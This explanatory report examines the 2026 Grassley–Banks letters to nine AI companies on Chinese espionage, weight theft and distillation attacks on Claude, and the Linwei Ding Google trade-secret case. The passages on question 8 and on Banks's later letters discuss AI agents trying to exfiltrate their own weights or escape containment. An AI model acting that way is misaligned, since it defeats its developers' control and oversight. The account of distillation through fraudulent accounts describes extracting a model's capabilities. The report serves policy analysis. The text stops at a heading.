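# The Grassley–Banks letters to nine AI companies on Chinese espionage

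## What did the senators ask, and whom did they ask?

On 29 April 2026, Republican US senators Chuck Grassley of Iowa and Jim Banks of Indiana sent near-identical letters about Chinese espionage to nine American AI companies, addressing each chief executive by name. They asked how the company protects its AI models from spies working for the People's Republic of China (PRC), what it does about disloyal or coerced employees, and whether it would tell the US government about a theft.

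Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department, the agency that prosecutes trade secret theft. Banks sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, as giga.law noted in *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*.

The senators wrote to Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. They also wrote to Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab, two former OpenAI executives who now lead start-ups. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, lists all the recipients and includes the standard text of the letter. The companies got the same questions about staff vetting,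 although they range in size from start-ups to Amazon, which has more than a million workers.

The senators sent the letters on Wednesday 29 April, the date given in The Reporter's *Senator Banks raises concerns over Chinese espionage targeting U.S. artificial intelligence sector*, a local newspaper's reprint of the announcement Banks put out on 30 April. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, published its release, *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*, on 1 May, so accounts that rely on it tend to date the letters to May. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley issued the same text under the same title, with a separate letter for each of the nine companies.

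The deadline is less certain. In the standard text, the senators request written responses by 26 May 2026, but Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, an exclusive report on the letters, gives 20 May. 26 May is more likely because the standard text is the senators' own. But that text is a template, with "XXX" in place of the company's name, and Axios quoted from the letter to Amazon, so the 20 May date may come from a copy that a company actually received. Only the individual letters could confirm the date. Either way, the companies had less than four weeks to respond.

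The standard text of the letters asks the companies to answer but mentions no obligation to do so, and the request came with no subpoena or penalty for silence. The letters were sent as attention from Congress was growing. Axios had reported that same week on classified briefings between lawmakers and leading AI firms.

### The senators' reasoning

Grassley and Banks begin by citing a jury's conviction earlier in 2026 of a former Google employee for stealing the company's AI secrets, and an April 2025 report on Chinese pressure on AI researchers. They then say that the value of a model's weights sets AI apart from other industries that spies have targeted.

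Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of billions of these values. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. That is why the senators liken stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint.

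The senators define weights with a quotation, "learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI", but the standard text on Banks's site names no source for it. The words match the summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND of how companies might protect weights from different kinds of attacker. The senators or their staff had evidently been reading the technical literature, which makes the looseness of some of their other terms more surprising.

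### The nine questions

In Question 1, the senators ask how each company vets its staff, detects insider threats, and monitors employees in roles with privileged access. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal, leak or sabotage, willingly or under pressure. *Insider threat*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US government's standards agency, defines the term more broadly to include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", which covers an engineer who opens a malicious attachment as well as one who sells secrets.

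Privileged access is permission to reach systems or files that most staff cannot. The same NIST glossary defines a *privileged user* as someone authorized to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. One example is an administrator who decides which colleagues can open the folder that holds the weights. This administrator might not normally work with the weights but could still give a thief access to them.

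In question 2, the senators ask which insider weaknesses the company believes the developers of the most advanced models share, based on public information and what the firms voluntarily tell one another. They also ask which remedies matter most. This is easier to answer candidly than question 1, which is about the company itself, because a company can describe a weakness without admitting to having it.

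In Question 3, the bluntest of the nine, the senators ask whether the company currently believes it can "robustly secure" its weights and "other sensitive insights" from Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. They set no standard for "robustly". One company might answer yes because it has held off every Chinese intrusion it has noticed, while another with better defences answers no because it doubts that it could withstand the full effort of a state intelligence service. A reader comparing those two replies would wrongly conclude that the first company is more secure.

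The senators also don't explain "other sensitive insights". The phrase could plausibly mean what a later RAND report calls "algorithmic insights", the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. If so, question 3 is much harder than it looks, because researchers who change jobs can take their knowledge of a method with them, which makes methods harder to protect than a file of weights.

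In Question 4, the senators ask how many people have now, and have had in the past, "direct or indirect privileged access" to a model's weights or to "weight-adjacent assets". They define neither phrase. Weight-adjacent assets plausibly include the code that trains the model, the keys that decrypt the weights, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Indirect access could range from that of the administrator described above to that of an engineer who maintains the software the model runs on. Two companies with the same arrangements might therefore report very different numbers, such as a few dozen people under a narrow reading and several hundred under a broad one.

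Microsoft, Amazon and Google also rent computing power to other businesses. The senators do not say whether these companies should count only staff who could access the company's own model weights, or also those who could access a customer's.

Axios led its report with questions 5 and 6, which are about nationality. In question 5 the senators ask how many PRC nationals the company employs, how many of them have the kinds of access covered in question 4, and how that number has changed. In question 6 they ask which roles or levels of access, "if any", the company considers so sensitive that it bars PRC nationals from them. They also ask more broadly which roles are the most sensitive and what screening and monitoring come with them.

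A PRC national is a citizen of the People's Republic of China, which is not the same as a person of Chinese descent, so the senators' question does not quite match their argument. Their opening paragraphs say that Chinese intelligence targets ethnic Chinese people in general, and that anyone with family or money on the mainland is especially open to pressure. Yet the answer to question 5 would leave out an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai and include a Chinese citizen with no remaining ties to the country. It would also group a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for twenty years as a permanent resident with one who arrived last month on a visa.

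The first part of question 5 also covers the entire workforce, including staff who don't work on AI or are outside the United States. For a company with offices in China, a worldwide total would mostly measure the size of those offices. Only the number with access to weights bears on espionage, and the request for that number is as vague as question 4.

Questions 7 and 8 concern what the company would tell the government. In Question 7, which deals with theft by people, the senators ask for the company's policy on notifying the US government when it "detects, suspects, or reasonably assesses" that a PRC or foreign-linked actor has accessed, copied or exfiltrated weights or other sensitive information. (To exfiltrate data is to copy it out of an organisation's systems without permission.) If the company has no policy, the senators want it to say so and explain why. The threshold is low, since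 suspicion is enough, and "foreign-linked" covers far more than China. The senators do not specify which agency the company should notify, or how soon.

Question 8 opens in nearly the same words but concerns the company's own AI models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own with access to software tools, rather than human spies. The senators ask what the company would report if such a system tried to exfiltrate weights, sent sensitive information to the PRC, or otherwise acted against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security. The question also covers incidents that don't involve China, such as a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server without any foreign government knowing.

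Question 8 covers a model's attempt to exfiltrate weights, whereas question 7 covers only information that someone has accessed, copied or exfiltrated. Read literally, the questions require a company to describe its policy on a failed escape by a model but not on a failed theft by a Chinese hacker. This is probably loose drafting. Banks separated the cases more clearly in a letter of 14 May, which Punchbowl News posted as *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026). He asked how companies should notify the government if the PRC steals an advanced model's weights, if an AI system attempts to exfiltrate its own, or if models behave unexpectedly in ways that endanger national security.

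Question 8 may have looked like the most speculative of the nine questions in April, but by the summer Banks had actual events to point to. In a letter released on 6 August (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he referred to "the recent OpenAI and Anthropic incidents" and asked what the country should prepare for if the next generation of systems tried to escape containment in a similar way.

In Question 9, Grassley and Banks ask what support from Congress or the government would help the company secure its technology, trade secrets and research from the PRC. Axios took this as a sign that the senators wanted to work with the companies on closing security gaps. The question is also easier to answer for a company that would prefer not to discuss its own weaknesses.

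### Gaps in the questions

The senators do not ask about distillation, which is the training of one model on another model's answers. Distillation copies abilities without copying weights, and it needs no insider because the answers can come through the service that paying customers use. A company might stretch "other sensitive information" in question 7 to include it, but the wording doesn't require that. The omission looks more significant now than it did in the spring. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that China-based AI companies were using distillation against leading American models.

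The April letters also do not distinguish between types of weights. They do not mention undisclosed models, which a company has trained and may use internally but has not released or announced. In the August letter, Banks asked how well companies protect these models and how difficult it would be for the PRC to steal the weights of the most powerful ones. Nobody needs to steal the weights of open-weight models, because their developers publish them for anyone to download. Banks wants American companies to release more open-weight models and has urged the Trump administration to create incentives, according to giga.law. A company that publishes some weights and guards others would have to work out for itself which models the senators meant.

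The omission of whistleblowers is stranger, because Grassley, one of the signers, has championed a bill to protect AI workers who report wrongdoing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes the bill's backing from more than twenty advocacy groups. Questions 7 and 8 cover only what the company would report. The senators do not ask what would happen to an employee who saw evidence of a theft, found that management wanted to keep quiet, and went to the government alone.

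They don't mention confidentiality either. Full answers to questions 1 and 6 would describe each company's defences and the jobs most worth infiltrating, and a careful security chief would hesitate to put that in a letter that might become public.

Grassley and Banks ask what a company believes about its security, how many people have access, and what it would do if it suffered a loss. They do not ask in any of the nine questions whether a theft has already happened, so a company that had lost a set of weights to China the previous year could answer every question accurately without mentioning it.

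## What would China gain by stealing a model's weights?

The senators compare stolen weights to a finished product rather than a blueprint, which is about right for the first weeks after a theft. But a thief would learn little from the weights about how to make the next model, and in AI the next model arrives within months.

### Getting the file out

In the letter released by Senator Jim Banks's office, the senators point out that weights can travel to China over a network. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A cap on outgoing data works as a defence because a longer transfer gives the company more chances to notice it.

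The thief could shrink the file first. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese developers have worked hard on compressing models into less precise number formats, some using only four bits per parameter. At half a byte each, the trillion parameters would take just over an hour to transfer on the fast connection and under five days on the slow one. But compressing a model that much can make it worse, and the thief would have to do it inside the victim's network without anyone noticing.

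### What the thief can do, and what is still missing

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model, along with the cost of the data and research behind it. Running the model costs far less. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study on protecting weights, said in an interview that training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) usually cost less than half a cent (Rodriguez and Harris, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, 2024). Training costs have grown since. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute think tank, cites an estimate of up to $400 million for a single large run in 2024.

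Running one copy takes little hardware by comparison. The one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, with some room left for the computation.

The thief can also remove the safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how customers use them. A company can't monitor a model running on the thief's computers, and Nevo noted that further training can remove the refusals. Similar training could adapt the model to new work, such as surveillance or hacking.

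Stealing a model's weights would not give China the computing power to offer the model to millions of people. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a short post by a researcher who has written on AI sabotage, argues that a state would make no money from selling access to a stolen model, because the original developer could run it more cheaply. These constraints limit the commercial damage more than the danger, because an intelligence service using the model to search foreign software for flaws would not need millions of users. It would also have every reason to keep the theft secret.

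A stolen copy also goes out of date. In 2024, Nevo thought a theft might still put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That estimate now looks too high for China. In testimony to the same House committee, *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) put China's best models about seven months behind America's. If that's right, stealing the best released American model would save a leading Chinese developer months of work. But Nevo was more worried about misuse, where the copy's age matters much less, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

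Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an undisclosed model if it greatly speeds up AI research, because the thief could also use it for research. Even then, the thief would be short of chips, since experiments use most of the computing power at many leading developers, according to Mahmood.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The senators' comparison understates the value of blueprints. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND report on protecting methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that some methods are worth more than any single model because they can improve one model after another. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that learned this technique before its developers published it could have improved every language model it trained from then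 on, though the technique alone would not have given it a working model.

Better methods would also help China cope with its shortage of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A developer that learned a year's worth of its rivals' improvements could therefore get almost three times as much out of the same hardware. Espionage would probably add less than that, because companies publish some of their improvements and competitors discover others independently.

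Some of these methods take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in a RAND workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Limits on outgoing data would not stop such a leak. Outsiders can work out other methods by watching what a product does.

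Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen method is useless to anyone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it. This is a real obstacle for a criminal gang but a much smaller one for China's leading developers, which already train their own models. They could use a good method immediately, although it might stay secret for only a few weeks before someone else found it.

### Distillation

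To distil an American model, a competitor opens accounts with the company that runs it, often through resellers that hide where the requests come from. It sends huge numbers of prompts that call for a skill it wants, such as writing software, and saves the replies. Then it trains its own model to produce similar replies, which gives that model some of the skill.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, gives the most detailed public account of how this works. The company said that three Chinese developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent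 accounts at once. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which makes better training material than the answer alone.

These figures are Anthropic's own counts of traffic on its systems. The company says it linked the campaigns to the three developers with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies.

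Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about the size of the weights file in the example above. Anthropic sent this text out in millions of separate replies to what looked like customers.

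Later reports give higher figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the think tank SCSP, adds 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators between 22 April and 5 June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report from September, puts one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges. The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. OpenAI has also made accusations, most recently against Moonshot on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

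Distillation gives a weaker copy than theft does. The competitor only imitates the skills it asked about. It also can't copy an undisclosed model, because it can only question models that the company lets customers use. But a distiller can switch to a better model whenever one is released, while a thief would have to break in again. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

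In a White House memo on 23 April 2026, six days before the senators sent their letters, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil leading American systems. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), he promised that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memo named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

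Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The same article describes the foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, which is misleading because distillation requires only accounts, even if fraudulent ones, and not a break-in.

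### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

American security agencies give distillation the most weight. In their joint warning from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three developers that Anthropic had accused in February, and say the Chinese government was probably aware.

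The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large, sophisticated effort can have a modest effect. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The list makes sense only if it covers later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Mahmood argues that China's best models have stayed a few months behind America's so consistently that independent invention is an unlikely explanation, whereas one would expect this pattern if each generation copied the last American one. But developers who had fewer chips and quickly reproduced published ideas might also stay a few months behind. SCSP warns that benchmark scores alone cannot separate China's own engineering gains from the effects of distillation. Mahmood, too, grants that it is hard to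 estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

Chan told the committee that the campaigns were serious but did "not fully explain" Chinese progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese developers have published real innovations. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, thinks Chinese developers would not suffer much even if they lost access to American models altogether (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026).

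Much of this disagreement is about which stage of training matters most. Another model's answers help most when a developer is teaching its own model to reason by imitation. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and must learn from its own successful attempts. Beren argues that the biggest gains now come from this later stage, and points out that DeepSeek successfully trained one reasoning model with reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient than first showing it examples to imitate.

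However, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also collect tasks for a model to practise on. So distillation can contribute to reinforcement learning, even if it can't supply the model's attempts. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that the grading had much effect, because there were so few samples. Lambert thinks distillation probably helps most when a developer moves into a field where American models are far ahead, and that it matters less overall as reinforcement learning grows.

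In Interconnects in February, Lambert called DeepSeek's share of the Claude traffic negligible but the MiniMax and Moonshot totals substantial. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens at a comparable stage of training, far fewer than he estimated for those two companies. He still did not consider distillation crucial to what the Chinese developers could do.

The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any impact on Kimi K3. The agencies may have intelligence he hasn't seen, but they have not published evidence that would settle the point.

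Most of the people in this argument have a stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models that they say others are copying, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Beren and Lambert build models partly from other models' output, so they have reason to see the practice as ordinary. The public evidence so far supports the claim that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but nobody has shown how much of any particular model's ability comes from it.

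Even a modest effect would matter for the senators' inquiry, because their questions are about theft and insiders. A company could answer all nine questions perfectly and still sell a Chinese firm the replies needed to train that firm's next model.

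## What happened in the Google case that the senators cited?

In their letters, Grassley and Banks cited a theft by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who copied confidential designs for the chips, networks and software in the company's AI data centres. The theft did not involve a model's weights. On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft and of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than four months after the senators wrote.

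### How Ding copied the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded the original charges, his job entitled him to read confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

By 2021 Ding was looking for work in China. A recruiter introduced him to several companies, with little success. Then in spring 2022 Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, asked for a video call. The Wire China, which published a detailed account of the trial, reports that the two men spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded his first 129 files.

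He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed details, such as the author's name and the original folder, that the company's monitoring software used to recognise confidential documents.

By May 2023, Ding had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. That explains why some reports put the theft at 2,000 pages and others at 14,000.

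The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip that Google designed for AI. They cover the chip's internal specifications, the machines built around it and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's machines that use graphics processing units, the more common type of AI chip, and the software that links them. The last two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the documents describe how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

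None of the seven categories includes model weights. To use the senators' comparison, Ding took blueprints for the factory rather than the product. Anyone using them would still have had to obtain the chips, build the data centre and train a model.

The prosecution and defence disagreed about how useful the documents were. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that prosecutors told the jury the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even part of Google's system from them.

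### Two start-ups and a one-way ticket

In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He did not tell Google about the job, and he spent that winter in China helping the company look for investors. He left Rongshu in April 2023. By the end of May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up programme that later took a 7% stake in it.

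Ding wanted Zhisuan to sell software for running large groups of AI chips. At a MiraclePlus event for investors in November 2023, he advertised his experience at Google. A company document from the same month described Google's platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, which offers money and other support to people who bring their expertise to China.

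In early December Google noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files. On a video call on 8 December, he told a company investigator that he had no other job, and he signed a statement that he had deleted every confidential file in his possession. The investigator closed the case. Later that month Ding downloaded to his own computer the documents he had taken in 2022 and 2023.

He had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January when he resigned on 26 December. Someone outside Google then told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home the day before his flight.

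A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secret.

### The two crimes

Both crimes involve knowingly taking a trade secret without permission. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because it is secret. The crimes differ in whom the thief intends to benefit.

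For trade secret theft, prosecutors had to prove that Ding intended the secrets to economically benefit anyone other than Google, including himself, and that he knew or intended that this would harm Google. The secrets also had to relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Each count carries up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or organisation acting as an arm of one. Each count carries up to fifteen years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

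Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He added that the benefit to the foreign government could be reputational, strategic or tactical.

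Even then, he called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than himself. The strongest evidence he saw was a Zhisuan memo about marketing its services to public universities and local governments.

At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information had already appeared in patents. Ding's lawyers also stressed that he had never sold or passed on the documents, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had. The jury took about three hours to convict him on all fourteen counts.

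In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, used almost the same words. Both descriptions go further than the charges required. Prosecutors only had to show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and they did not allege in the indictment that he had any contact with Chinese intelligence officers.

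### Why the judge threw out the espionage convictions

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria in February to overturn the verdict, and the request was still pending when the senators cited the case in April. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. He put off deciding whether Ding had also meant to benefit the Chinese government.

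The answer to that question depended on dates. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with the Chinese state came from the following autumn. In the indictment's section on Ding's intent to benefit the government, prosecutors list a presentation citing state policy, the talent programme application and the Zhisuan memo. All three date from November or December 2023, more than six months after the last of the earlier uploads.

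Prosecutors first argued that jurors could infer Ding's earlier intentions from what he did later. Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, said jurors could reasonably conclude that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

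Prosecutors also argued that Ding stole the secrets again in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer and was openly seeking state partners. Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information twice by moving it from one place to another. He also told prosecutors that they had not presented the downloads to the jury as a theft. The indictment supports him on this point, since it dates all fourteen counts to between June 2022 and 17 April 2023.

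On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that there was no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it. In his view, Ding had by late 2023 merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

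The ruling is most persuasive on the dates. It is less persuasive on whether making money from a government rules out benefiting it, because a customer usually gains something from what it buys. Chhabria had allowed the case to go to trial partly because Zhisuan planned to sell services to public bodies. Prosecutors may be able to use this on appeal, but they would still have to show that Ding had such customers in mind when he took the files.

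### Sentence, appeals and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

Both sides are appealing. Ding is challenging his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, while the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated. The main question in the government's appeal is likely to be the one Chhabria answered, whether any rational jury could have found the necessary intent. If the judges decide one could have, they can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

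On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities in the MiraclePlus network, which IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) names. It used a 2022 law against the theft of American trade secrets, which it had first applied in February to a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the listing for one MiraclePlus fund, which blocks the fund's property and prohibits all transactions with it except importing goods.

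The sanctions do not contradict Chhabria's ruling. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of trade secrets, which is different from saying that the Chinese government benefited.

The case against MiraclePlus is harder to reconcile with the trial, where prosecutors alleged that Ding had deceived the programme as well as Google. They said he had listed a Google vice president as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. They also said a product video he sent with his application actually showed Google's technology. MiraclePlus may not have known that, but it hosted an event at which Ding proposed to replicate Google's platform.

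China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's progress in AI came from its own research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The August ruling matters more to the senators' argument than the sanctions do. The FBI had called Ding's case the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Unless the government wins its appeal, the case is no longer an example of a proven theft for the Chinese state, though it is still an example of an employee stealing AI secrets to build a business in China.

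### What Google's security missed

The case is also relevant to the senators' first question, about how companies detect insider threats. Ding began uploading files in May 2022, and Google did not discover those uploads until late December 2023. Google's own monitoring had caught only the 66 files from that December. The company found the rest after the outside tip, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits it with detecting the theft.

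The volume of file transfers made Ding's copying harder to detect. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices, so a monitoring tool that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would give analysts about 6,000 false alarms a day. Ding's copying method added to the difficulty because it removed the details that might have distinguished his files from ordinary ones.

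By 8 December, Google had a named suspect, Ding, and a record of his past activity, so volume does not explain why the investigator accepted his signed statement and closed the case. When Google searched his history three weeks later, it found the uploads.

Google also had a system that compared where an employee's badge was used with where the employee logged in. While Ding was in China that December, an intern scanned his badge at a Google office on three days at his request. Google failed to flag the mismatch. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for one another after Google required staff to return to the office.

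Limiting access to the documents might have helped more than monitoring everyone who opened them. Prosecutors said in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work related to them. That is hard to reconcile with the defence's claim that more than 160,000 people could open many of the files, though the defence may have chosen the most widely shared documents.

Stealing model weights would take a different method from Ding's, and Google would have different chances to stop it. Ding could copy design documents into a notes app a page at a time because people can read them, but nobody could do that with a terabyte of weights. His case therefore doesn't show that Google guards its weights as loosely as it guarded those documents.

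## How strong is the other evidence of Chinese spying on AI companies?

Apart from the Google case, the senators rely on an unnamed "April 2025 report". This is almost certainly *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) by Harris and Harris, because the date and wording match. In the text published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the senators write that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, targets ethnic Chinese people "as a matter of national policy". Harris and Harris write "as a matter of highest-level national policy". Both texts then single out people with family or financial ties to mainland China.

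The report is by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, according to Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They spent a year studying how the government might run a project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and how China might steal from it or sabotage it. They interviewed over 100 people, including AI researchers, company executives and former intelligence officers, and toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers. In the public version, they replaced sensitive passages with asterisks of random length, so readers can't tell how much is missing.

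Harris and Harris do not name the people behind their main claims about espionage:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy | Several former defence and intelligence officers |
| China puts pressure on people through their relatives, in escalating steps | Intelligence professionals, number not given |
| China has obtained unpublished Google research | One former senior intelligence official |
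| The leading AI companies are "almost certainly severely penetrated" | One former defence official |
| Foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights | AI company insiders, number not given, from an investigation that ended in early 2024 |
| China knows all the American companies' algorithmic secrets | The authors' own inference |

People who know about espionage first-hand can rarely speak openly, so the anonymity is not a sign of bad faith. But outsiders can't check what the sources knew, or whether several were repeating the same rumour. Gladstone also sells advice on the dangers it describes.

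### How well the report supports its claims

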